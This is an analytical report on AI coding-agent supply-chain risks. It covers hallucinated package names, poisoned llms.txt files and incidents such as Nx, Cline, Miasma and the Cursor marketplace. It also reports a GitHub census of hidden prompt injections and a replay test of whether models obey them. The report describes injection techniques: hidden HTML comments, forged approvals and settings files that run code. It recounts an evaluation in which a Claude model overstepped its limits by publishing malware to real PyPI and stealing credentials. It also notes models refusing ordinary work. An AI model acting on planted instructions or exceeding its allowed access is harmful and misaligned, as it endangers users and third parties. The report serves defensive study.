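Naked Security advised companies to stop their update tools from consulting public registries unnecessarily. Almost two years later, the same confusion affected PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models. PyTorch's experimental "nightly" builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which the project served from its own package index. Somebody else registered that name on PyPI, and people who installed the nightly build on Linux with pip from 25 to 30 December 2022 received that package instead. In a notice published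 on 31 December, PyTorch (2022) attributed this to PyPI taking precedence over the project's index, whereas in Willison's account pip chooses by version number.

The false torchtriton contained a program that collected the computer's name, the user's name and the environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys. It also took the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and up to 1,000 files smaller than about 100 kilobytes from the home directory, and sent everything to an outside server. The program ran only when code loaded the triton component, which PyTorch did not do by default. Some people who installed the package will therefore have lost nothing, and blocking install scripts would not have protected the others.

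PyTorch learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December. It withdrew the affected builds, switched to a dependency with a new name, and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. Users of the stable releases were not at risk. The notice gives no number of victims.

The uploader later denied any malicious intent and deleted the data, according to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022). Even if that is true, the uploader copied people's private keys without their consent, whereas Birsan collected enough to prove his point from companies that had invited such tests. The owners of the copied keys had to assume that the keys were no longer secret.

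### Names that models invent

Birsan and the torchtriton uploader copied names their targets already used. A coding agent can also ask for a package that has never existed, because models predict likely text and may produce a plausible name that nobody has registered. Security researchers call registering such names slopsquatting. According to *Package Security Problems for AI Agents*, agents find packages "without a human glancing at the name".

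Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an early demonstration by the researcher Bar Lanyado, who asked several models 2,500 questions covering five programming ecosystems and noted which invented package names kept recurring. One was huggingface-cli, which is close to the correct name for installing a tool from the AI company Hugging Face. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Security scanners and other automated systems also download new packages, so the count doesn't show how many people the models misled.

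*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) adds that other projects later listed Lanyado's package as a dependency, which is better evidence than the download count. Spracklen and colleagues also made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names, using 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. Half the prompts came from popular questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers then worked out which packages each sample needed and compared them with lists of everything on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

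The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The nonexistent packages had 205,474 different names. The average rate of invented packages was 21.7% for open models and 5.2% for the commercial ones, which were all GPT models from OpenAI. The best of these three, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%.

Those percentages are shares of the packages that models named, and most of those names would not have led directly to an installation. Only 7% of the output contained an explicit install command. For the rest, Spracklen and colleagues asked the same model which packages were needed, once by showing it the finished code and once by repeating the original task. A programmer who got a missing-package error might well ask the model too. An agent would be more likely to run the install command itself and see whether it worked.

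A squatter needs a name that models will invent again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each of them ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Most of the invented names (81%) appeared in the output of only one model.

Those models are now old. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five newer ones in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In November, Churilov checked every suspect name against the live registries:

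| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model among the five, did about as well as the others, so the large gap of 2024 has closed among leading models. The rates are close to those of the GPT models in 2024, which suggests no progress in two years, but the comparison is rough. Churilov took package names from install commands and import lines rather than asking the models for lists. The models also had little chance to reason, since GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning and neither Claude model used extended thinking. On the other hand, the prompts have been public since January 2025, and models that saw them in training may have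 had an advantage.

This is hard to measure. The earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they counted some correct code as wrong. In Python, the name a program imports can differ from the name of the package. The image-processing package scikit-image, for instance, is imported as skimage. The line "import skimage" is therefore correct, but an instruction to install skimage refers to a different package.

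All five models invented 104 names in common, so a squatter who registered one of these could reach customers of several AI companies. Not all of them can be registered, because four sit under a prefix that belongs to an organisation on npm, and PyPI prohibits some names. More than half of the 104 are one character away from the name of a real package, so models and people who mistype names are partly exposed to the same squatters.

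### Agents that can look names up

Churilov tested models that answered from memory, but an agent can search the registry before it chooses a package. If an agent tries to install an unregistered package, it gets an error and can try something else, so an invented name becomes dangerous only when somebody has registered it.

Retrieval, which means finding relevant material and giving it to the model before it answers, reduces invented package names, though by how much depends on the test. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (August 2026) tried several remedies on eight models, some of them very small. With no remedy, 24.7% of the Python packages the models named did not exist. Retrieval worked best, lowering the rate to 11.5%. Some methods that only changed how a model picks its next word made the problem worse, and one raised the rate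 to 32.3%.

Rubino found a much larger improvement in *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting*, which tested how often ten models accepted 30 package names that models were already known to invent. The models included recent Claude and GPT versions and small models that run on a personal computer. Without help, acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 87%, and a small coding model did worst. With access to DepScope, a package look-up service, no model exceeded 3%. Rubino makes DepScope, and the test favoured it because names already recorded as inventions are the easiest for a look-up service to catch. The benchmark also measures only whether a model accepts a bad name, not how often it would invent one.

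Product-grade coding agents have also added dependencies that do not exist. Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* gives an example from a leading agent of the time. Nobody has yet published how often current agents do this during ordinary work with full access to a registry, which is the figure a user would most want.

Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking whether a package exists won't stop this attack if the attacker has already registered the invented name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) gives an idea of how often a suspicious name is already registered. In 385 runs with coding models on a local computer, an automatic classifier flagged 179 of 823 package names. About half of the flagged names did not exist. The others existed on PyPI, but the classifier marked their listings as suspicious.

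*Names Can Hurt* describes this second group as squats and low-quality lookalikes, which seems too strong for some of them. The name flagged most often, 36 times, was pil, the old Python Imaging Library, which Pillow replaced after development stopped. An agent that asks for pil has outdated knowledge, and this can happen without anyone planting a package. Other flagged names may have been registered in bad faith, but a suspicious listing doesn't prove that a package contains malware. The result does show that an agent needs to know more than whether a package exists, such as its age and publisher.

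### Unclaimed names in llms.txt files

Sometimes a wrong package name comes from a document the model is reading rather than from the model itself. llms.txt is a guide to a website, written for AI models. Jeremy Howard of Answer.AI proposed the format in September 2024, according to ai.rud.is (2026). The file holds a short summary and a list of links with descriptions, and a companion file, llms-full.txt, holds the full text of the linked pages. The format is not a formal standard, but it is widely used. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* covers more than half a million of these documents.

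In August 2026 the security researcher Alon Hertz published a study of mistakes in these files. Hertz collected 8,265 of them from 6,214 working domains, all run by large technology firms, defence contractors or Fortune 500 companies. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that 120 of the files, each on a different site, pointed to packages or internet domains that nobody had registered. That is about one site in fifty. *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the 120 files contained 227 install commands.

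The causes were probably mundane. TechRadar lists human error, renamed or abandoned packages, faulty copying, and model-written documentation that was wrong. In the last case, other people's agents can treat what the model made up as an instruction.

Hertz registered some of the unclaimed names and published harmless packages that sent back a report when installed. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company's network in less than an hour. A few dozen more followed from other large firms and startups. The packages also recorded which program had started each installation, and Heaton writes that these programs were the coding agents Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

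This is stronger evidence about agents than Lanyado's download count, because it identifies the software that installed the packages and places it inside working companies. It doesn't show whether a person had approved the command or what task the agent was doing. Neither TechRadar nor Heaton reports how many names Hertz registered, how many agents read one of the files and installed nothing, or how the installations were divided among the three agents. The study therefore shows that agents install such packages on corporate networks, but not how often they do so or which agent is least likely to install them.

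Better models would fix only part of this. An agent that never invented a name would still find these names in the documentation, and once somebody had registered them, a registry search would find them too. There was also no prompt injection for a filter to detect, because the website's owner did want readers to install packages with those names, and the agent followed the instructions. The owner can remove the danger by correcting the file, but an agent's user has no control over that.

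### How much of this is malicious?

Attackers have long used misleading package names to trick human developers. Spracklen and colleagues cite more than 1,200 documented attacks of this kind over six years, including misspellings and imitations of well-known brands. There is far less evidence of malicious use of names that models invent, and the best of it comes from an accident.

Churilov had meant to show the list of shared names only to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, but published it by mistake on 30 April 2026, a day after sending it to them. The list stayed online until November, which made it possible to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. Publication had no visible effect. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names in the study, and the share was about 1% for both published and unpublished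 names. However, the groups were small, and the comparison could have detected only a large increase.

Only one of the 25 registrations was shown to be hostile. It was an npm package containing malware, and npm removed it. Another was an empty placeholder whose publisher said it was reserving the name, and a third had no code. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, which may be harmless because researchers and defenders also register such names.

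The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it. Whoever planted it may have been targeting people who mistype package names, not models. Churilov reports no victims in any of these cases. There is good evidence that malware has appeared under names that models suggest, but not that anyone installed it on a model's advice.

Attackers may also be trying to influence which real package an agent picks. According to longform.social, ReversingLabs found malicious packages with long boasts in their READMEs about how well the packages worked, and concluded that the boasts were probably aimed at coding agents rather than developers.

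In the best-documented case of harm from an unclaimed package name, the attacker was an AI model, and nobody had intended the harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Claude found instructions for the company's new developers that named a Python package nobody had registered, and it published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI. It had first reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

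The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs Python packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. The company had no connection with the test, and Claude had not known the company existed.

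## How have outside attackers aimed at coding agents?

Intruders, unlike squatters, tamper with packages and tools that people already use. Since July 2025, several have targeted coding agents, either to use the agent against its user or to reach the people who run one.

### Amazon Q: an order to delete files

Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, is available as an extension for Microsoft's code editor VS Code and as an agent that runs in a terminal. In July 2025, Amazon shipped version 1.84.0 of the extension with an outsider's code in it. This code was supposed to call the terminal agent when the extension started, according to Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) reports that the injected commands were meant to delete the user's files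 and cloud resources.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's build system held a GitHub access token (a kind of password for programs) with inappropriate permissions. The intruder used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process included that code automatically. Nudge Security says the intruder got in through a pull request, which may have been an earlier stage of the same intrusion.

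The planted code never ran because it contained a syntax error, and AWS concluded that it had changed nothing in any customer's environment. This lucky failure doesn't show how well the agent resists bad instructions, because the instructions never reached the model.

AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. Its bulletin does not give the release date of 1.84.0 or the number of people who installed it. The first version of the bulletin, on 23 July, described an attempted code modification that had not affected any end users. Two days later, AWS acknowledged that the malicious code had gone out with the extension and asked users to remove any remaining copies.

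The intruder contacted the news site 404 Media and wanted to expose Amazon's "AI security theater", according to BeyondMachines. That motive doesn't explain why the code included an order to delete things. Birsan had made a similar point in 2021 with a script that only reported back to him. The syntax error might have been deliberate, but AWS's bulletin doesn't address this.

### Nx: malware that used the victims' AI tools

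A month later, attackers used coding agents to search their victims' computers. Nx is a build system for JavaScript and TypeScript projects, with millions of downloads a week. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) describes how a flaw in Nx's CI set-up on GitHub let the attackers steal a token for publishing Nx packages on npm. They published the first malicious versions on 26 August 2025, five days after the flaw was introduced.

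Each malicious version had an install script that collected passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. According to Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*, the script also checked the machine for the Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q command-line tools. If it found one, it prompted the tool to help look for sensitive files. In *s1ngularity*, Kurmi (2025) calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to search a computer and steal data.

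The Nx malware started the agent itself, as the user would have done, so this was not indirect prompt injection. Training a model to prioritize the user's instructions does little to stop this attack, because the request appears to come from the user.

The packages were available for four hours according to Nx's account (Strumpflohner, *S1ngularity*) and for just over five according to Kurmi. The malware uploaded what it stole to public GitHub repositories. BeyondMachines reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files there. These totals don't separate what the AI tools found from what the script collected by itself.

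On 28 August, after the malicious packages had been removed, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make some victims' private repositories public, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*. Nx also discovered that its VS Code extension had been installing the malicious versions automatically, so some victims had not chosen to update. Within hours, it released a version of the extension without that feature.

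Nx removed the packages and revoked its publishing tokens. It then required two-step login and moved to npm's trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from a named build process without a stored token. A team member must now approve outsiders' proposed changes before the project's CI server runs them.

### Cline: a bug report that could give orders

The Nx malware was already running on a victim's machine when it called an agent. To attack Cline, somebody needed only a GitHub account.

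Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up a separate agent, based on Claude, to sort bug reports filed on GitHub. This agent could run commands, and Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) acknowledges that a stranger could therefore have used a bug report to make it run code on Cline's CI server. From there, the stranger could have interfered with the process that published Cline's nightly test versions and stolen its credentials.

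Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, points out in *Clinejection* that those credentials would also have worked for Cline's regular releases. Cline had recently celebrated five million installations. Khan tried the attack on a copy of the repository, using his own account. The agent, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, obeyed every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried. The later Opus 4.7 refused the jqwik instruction in Batllet's session, but the two cases differ in too many ways to show that newer models are safer.

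Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and sent three more messages over the next five weeks. The only response was a ticket number that looked automated. Cline removed the sorting agent within half an hour of Khan publishing his findings on 9 February, by which time the flaw had been open for 50 days.

Someone else had probably found it by then. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly builds failed in a way that Khan recognised from a testing tool he had written and made public. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed him and claimed to have working credentials for publishing Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced every credential.

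Cline had deleted the wrong npm token, leaving the exposed one active. Its staff had checked an npm page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed token. On 17 February, somebody used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change from the previous release was an added install script, which installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

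Cline published a clean version after about eight hours. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the bad version in that time, and Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the editor extensions were unaffected and that Cline has since changed how it publishes to npm so that it can prove its identity through GitHub's build service.

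Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rates the overall impact as low, and Cline calls the added script "benign". OpenClaw is a legitimate project, but users got a second agent they had not asked for, and whoever held the token could have published something much worse.

Khan considers the sorting agent the most obvious way for the thief to have gotten the token, but couldn't confirm that the thief used it.

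### Miasma: a worm in the settings files

Miasma is a worm that steals developers' credentials and uses them to copy itself into other projects those developers can change. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes how, on 3 June 2026, the worm spread through 57 malicious npm packages and through direct changes to source code in more than 120 GitHub repositories, including Microsoft's durabletask.

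In one widely used project, the worm added settings files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code and altered the project's test command. It labelled the commit a routine dependency update. All five changes were set up to run the same hidden program. Downloading the project was safe, but opening it in one of these tools or running its tests could start the worm.

Most of these routes did not involve a model's judgement. Claude Code and Gemini CLI can run a command from a project's settings whenever a session begins, and the harness does so before the model reads anything. VS Code can similarly run a command when someone opens a folder. Only the file for Cursor relied on the agent following a written rule to run the program as part of setting up the project.

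VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI ask whether the user trusts an unfamiliar folder before running commands from it. SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code* argues that developers dismiss this question as they would a cookie banner. The question also doesn't reappear for a project that the user already trusts, so a regular contributor who downloaded the latest changes might never see it. Gemini CLI warns users again if a command has changed, but Claude Code did not when SafeDep wrote.

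Each project stayed infected until somebody cleaned it, so the length of exposure varied. SafeDep found 123 affected repositories and considers this a minimum because GitHub's search doesn't cover everything. The worm posted stolen credentials in public repositories, and researchers found two accounts with more than 200 such repositories each. That confirms substantial theft but doesn't establish the number of victims.

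It also infected five of one maintainer's projects within 49 seconds. His account was suspended during the incident, so his wife posted the warning.

GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories on 5 June to contain the worm. Hyrax's *Miasma* (2026) reports this figure but also presents it as the number of repositories the worm "hit". Antunovic's *Miasma Worm* describes the shutdown as a response to one malicious change in durabletask. The number of infected Microsoft repositories may therefore have been much smaller than 73.

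Two weeks earlier, on 19 May, a related worm compromised 323 npm packages and also used Claude Code and VS Code settings files for this purpose, according to Hive Security. These files are useful to attackers partly because an altered settings file can still run a malicious package's code after the developer uninstalls the package.

Amazon Q's editor plugins had a comparable weakness. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958*, published on 23 June 2026, reports that the plugins could automatically run commands from a malicious project's configuration files once the user had trusted the project. Version 1.65.0 of the underlying software fixed this.

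### Cursor: a false copy of Claude Code

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, runs its own marketplace for extensions. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the marketplace offered a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on 29 October 2026, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. At most 5,000 users received it. The notice first named only version 2.1.313, but Cursor later revised it to add version 2.1.312 and specify that the Windows and macOS editions were affected. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee said the company's own channels were clean.

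Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to a supplier, the AI company Fireworks, and that Fireworks exposed. An attacker used the key to copy records of old coding-agent sessions that Cursor had shared for model training. A few of these records still contained credentials. The attacker used them to get into some of Cursor's internal tools and there found a way to change what the marketplace served.

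The false copies of the extension were only in a cache, a temporary store that Cursor used to deliver downloads faster. The attacker never touched Anthropic's systems or Open VSX, the public collection from which Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions, so anyone who inspected the extension at its source would have found nothing wrong.

The tampered extension tried to open a backdoor that would let the attacker log in to the user's computer. On most machines this failed because the extension lacked the required administrator rights and the attacker's code contained errors. The extension could still add the attacker's login key, install scripts that kept running after the extension was gone, and send out details such as the user's name, email address and internet address. Cursor therefore warned users that uninstalling the extension might not be enough. Cursor has reported no case of the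 attacker logging in to a user's computer this way.

The attacker got into more at Cursor itself: archived source code, a limited amount of customer support data, and summaries of some users' conversations with coding agents. Cursor removed the false extension, had the attacker's server shut down, rebuilt the marketplace and replaced the credentials for all its internal systems. It also cut off Fireworks' access to its data. Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November, and it blocked that attempt.

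### Which attacks needed a model to obey?

| Incident | Ordinary code | Text that a model had to obey | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Was meant to start the agent | An order to delete files and cloud resources | None, because the code failed |
| Nx | Stole credentials during installation | A request to search for sensitive files | Over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens leaked |
| Cline | Installed OpenClaw | Probably an instruction in a bug report | About 4,000 downloads of the bad release |
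| Miasma | Stole credentials and spread the worm | Only the rule for Cursor | Over 120 repositories infected |
| Cursor marketplace | Did everything | None | At most 5,000 users received the extension |

Ordinary code was enough in the Cursor marketplace attack and for most of what Miasma did. The Nx malware could steal credentials without help from an AI tool. The plan in the Amazon Q case needed both the code and the model to work. Cline is the only one of the five cases in which planted text may have given an attacker initial access, and even there the attacker reached users through an ordinary install script.

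A model that ignored every planted instruction would have removed the vulnerability in Cline's bug-report system and blocked Miasma's route through Cursor, but it would not have protected the people who installed the fake Claude Code extension. All five incidents also involved a credential that someone had stolen, exposed or given too many permissions. Companies that want to protect agent users therefore have a good deal of conventional security work to do, even if prompt injection is solved.

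None of these attacks is a confirmed case of an agent deleting a user's work. jqwik's trap relied on text more than any of them did, because the model would have had to do all the damage. The closest recent parallel is an attempt that the security company Forever Security described on 22 October 2026. A text file in a Downloads folder was written to persuade OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*. Codex would have had to obey the text, but the package, as ordinary malicious code, would then have done the damage.

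Attacks through text are probably more common than these five incidents suggest, though many may fail. A malicious release remains in a registry or on thousands of computers, where researchers can analyze it, but when an agent follows a malicious instruction in a bug report, the only trace may be a strange command in a log that nobody reads.

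## How common are planted instructions, and do agents obey them?

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million texts on GitHub for instructions that an agent would receive but a person viewing the page would not see. They wanted to measure how often people plant such instructions, including attempts that never made the news. In November 2026 they reported that attacks were rare. Four of the five current models they tested on the attacks obeyed none of them. But the attackers had concentrated on a few prominent projects, and the search did not cover the output of packages, where jqwik put its message.

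### How the GitHub census worked

Two thirds of the texts come from a complete record of the public issues and pull requests that appeared on GitHub from June to September 2026. The rest come from GH Archive, a public collection of GitHub activity, and go back to August 2025. The GH Archive texts include comments, which the complete record lacks. But GH Archive's coverage has fallen, and in August 2026 it held only about 2% as many issues as the complete record. Nakibly and Babo also collected the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

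Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they set aside text from review tools and repository owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of those were false alarms. Many were ordinary English that happened to match, and others came from people discussing or testing prompt injection.

They therefore searched for concealment instead of wording. In issues, pull requests and comments, they looked for HTML comments, which GitHub leaves out of the page it displays but keeps in the raw text that agents usually read. In READMEs they also looked for invisible characters and other ways of hiding text. They then narrowed down the issues, pull requests and comments in stages:

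| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Contained hidden text, apart from routine marks that GitHub apps leave | 4,902,477 |
| A fast model thought the text might be aimed at an AI | 34,448 |
| A stronger model agreed | 13,141 |
| The text did not come entirely from the project's own forms | 5,251 |
| Human reviewers confirmed it | 2,281 |

The check for forms removed 60% of what the two models had kept. Many projects give contributors a form with hidden notes on how to fill it in, and GitHub copies those notes into every new report. Without this check, the researchers would have blamed thousands of contributors for text that came from the projects' forms.

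Human review had the largest effect on the count of attacks. Of the items the reviewers read, the stronger model had labeled 1,019 as "attack", but only 32 of those were attacks. The reviewers found another 11 among items the model had put in a milder category. A count based on the model's labels alone would have been more than twenty times too high.

Reviewers could correct false alarms but not recover attacks that the models had already discarded. The fast first-stage model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, later obeyed several of the attacks when Nakibly and Babo tested it as an agent. During screening, they had told it to treat the hidden text purely as data, but it may still have misjudged some of that text.

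Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it tries to make somebody else's agent act against that party, whoever wrote it. An outsider who tells a project's agent to skip a security check is attacking it, but a project that tells its own agent to skip an issue is just configuring it. They excluded owners' tests of their own agents and clearly labelled tests that could do no harm. They counted attempts to send data to an outside collection service, even though security researchers often use such services to show that an attack works. Six of the attacks were of this kind, so some of the attackers may have been researchers.

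### What people hide in text for agents

Only 43 of the 2,281 findings, or 2%, were attacks. In the largest group, 1,519 findings, projects were coordinating their own agents. For example, one agent might leave a hidden note that it has claimed a task so that the others don't take it. Another 374 findings steered what an agent wrote, often by telling a project's AI reviewer which language to use. The remaining 345 were defensive, and most told contributors' agents to stay out of certain parts of a pull request or to identify themselves.

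The coordination notes could become a security problem because they are plain text in public discussions, and anyone who can comment can type a similar one. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes in ten projects that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. They saw no attacker copy a project's real notes, and they did not examine whether agents check who wrote a note. The rate of coordination notes among new issues and pull requests rose fivefold between June and September.

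The 43 attacks had three kinds of goal:

- Nineteen tried to steal secrets, such as the access token of an agent running on a project's CI server.
- Sixteen tried to use the agent for a side job. A single account was responsible for eleven of these. It posted the same request in eleven of its own repositories, asking any agent that worked on the issue to star its projects and follow it first.
- Eight tried to forge an agent's verdict, for instance by telling an agent that sorts bug reports that somebody had already approved this one.

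Some of the planted tasks were small. A feature request for a Discord game contained hidden instructions for the coding agent to give the requester a million points whenever he used the new command, and not to mention this during review.

Nakibly and Babo put none of the attacks in a category for destroying work, so jqwik's original instruction looks unusual, at least compared with what people hide on GitHub.

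READMEs are a closer comparison with jqwik because maintainers write them. Of the two million popular repositories, 107 had hidden instructions for AI in their READMEs, and four of those contained attacks. The four contained only two distinct texts, since each also appeared in a renamed copy of its repository. In one, the project's lead developer told language models to buy a particular token. The other told coding agents to carry out a long installation and training process without asking the user for confirmation. The second is a borderline case, since its author may only have wanted the installation to go smoothly. The researchers also scanned 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories and found no attacks, so it appears that few maintainers attack their visitors this way.

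Posted attacks tend to stay online. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 were still up with their hidden text intact. Eight had disappeared, including the seven repeated requests for stars, which the account's owner had removed along with the repositories. Only one targeted project had deleted an attack. Closing an issue does not remove its text, so an agent that searches old issues can still find it.

### How likely is a project to be attacked?

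Forty-three attacks in 142.7 million items is about one in 3.3 million. At that rate, a project that receives 1,000 issues, pull requests and comments a month could expect about one attack every 275 years.

That average describes very few real projects. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were in repositories belonging to six organisations: Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic. Google's Gemini CLI received four, more than any other repository. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and the last of the four attacks, on 19 August 2026, was number 28,901. So at least one in about 7,200 of all the issues and pull requests opened there by then was an attack, more than 400 times the average rate.

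Twenty-four of the attacks addressed an agent that the project itself ran, usually one that sorted new issues. Nine of these named the agent's tools or output fields, which appear only in the project's workflow files, so the attackers must have read those files first. Most of the attackers' accounts were well established, with a median age of 2.8 years among those that still exist.

A project's exposure therefore depends much more on whether it is well known and lets an agent read reports from strangers than on how many messages it receives. A company that develops its software privately has almost no exposure by this route. But its coding agents still read the output of public packages, and the census does not estimate that risk.

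The census covers only text that GitHub hides from human readers. It would not have counted an instruction in source code, a commit message, AGENTS.md or an issue's visible title, so it leaves out both jqwik's message and Miasma's rule for Cursor. The figure of one in 3.3 million is therefore a lower bound for GitHub and does not cover packages.

The number of attacks shows no clear trend either. There were 15 in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September, and the eleven requests for stars account for most of the June figure.

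Both researchers work for Radware, and Nakibly also works at the Technion, an Israeli university. Radware is a security company, so it stands to gain if people worry about attacks, but the researchers concluded that attacks are rare. They published every finding with a note explaining its classification.

### Would the attacks have worked?

Nakibly and Babo tested whether agents would obey by replaying all 43 attacks without touching any live project. They gave each model a short description of its job, such as sorting issues or reviewing code, followed by the title and raw text of the item containing the attack. The model could ask to run a command, read a file, add a label or post a comment. These tools were mock-ups, so nothing ran, and they recorded what the model asked for. Each model gave one response per attack.

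The researchers then repeated the test with the HTML comments removed to see what a model would have done anyway. They counted a model as obeying only if it took the attacker's action with the hidden text and not without it. They reviewed by hand every response that an automatic judge had marked as obedient.

| Model | Obeyed, out of 43 | Gave no answer | Pointed out the planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
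| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, obeyed 19% of the attacks, one of them only in part. It followed four of the eight that tried to forge a verdict and four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. In one case it printed details of its environment and contacted the attacker's address. Nakibly and Babo point out that small, fast models are a natural choice for an agent that has to read every new issue. The cheapest model may therefore do the job most exposed to text from strangers.

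The other four protected the project in different ways. Opus gave no answer in about half the runs, which kept the secrets safe but left the legitimate work undone. Some of these refusals had little to do with the hidden text, since Opus still gave no answer to six items after the researchers removed it. GPT-5.6 Terra always answered and kept the project safe from these attacks, but it mentioned the hidden text in only three cases, so the project's developers would usually not have known about the attempt.

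Zero out of 43 is a good result, but by the usual statistical standard the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. A model that obeyed 7% of attacks like these would have about a 5% chance of obeying none of 43 independent ones. The same kind of calculation gives a range of roughly 10% to 33% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Even those ranges are too narrow, because the attacks were not independent. Eleven were the same request from one account, and several others came in batches. If each batch counts as a single case, only 28 cases remain and the upper limit for the other four models rises to about 10%. Opus also refused some runs, leaving only 21 in which it answered, so the rate at which it obeys when it does answer could be as high as 13%.

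The test may also have misjudged the risk in other ways. A model's answers vary, so a single try would probably miss an attack that works one time in ten. Some attacks needed several steps, and the test covered only the first. The real projects' instructions and permissions might have made their agents safer or less safe than the researchers' versions.

Together, the two parts of the study show that the average risk can mislead. A typical project will almost certainly never receive one of these attacks, so the choice of model hardly matters for this risk. But if a project receives four, as Gemini CLI did, and its agent has an independent 19% chance of obeying each one, there is about a 56% chance that at least one will work.

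Removing HTML comments stopped every attack in the replay, but it would also have removed the projects' own coordination notes. It does not stop instructions planted in a test log, because those are visible text.

### What website owners plant

People plant instructions on ordinary websites too, though usually for different reasons. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 collection for 3,963 telltale phrases and, after checking the matches, confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages. Those pages came from only 285 of the collection's 24.8 million sites, or about one site in 87,000. The study found about 3,300 more instructions through two search services that scan internet-connected machines.

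Nakibly and Babo compare their rate of 16 findings per million items with roughly 13 per million pages on the web. The web figure is a little too high because it includes the extra 3,300, and without them it is about 10. The two rates are also hard to compare because one team searched for suspicious phrases and the other for hidden text, and because web pages are not much like GitHub comments.

Many of the instructions planted on the web are crude and repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues sorted 95% of the instructions into 54 basic wordings, the most common of which told the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Most of the planted instructions seem meant to spoil the output of programs that copy websites' content, or to stop those programs from reusing it. About 1,500 tried to promote something or improve its reputation, and only 13 tried to extract secrets. On GitHub,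 by contrast, stealing secrets was the most common goal of the attacks. One likely reason is that an agent on GitHub often holds credentials worth stealing, while a program that collects web pages may have none.

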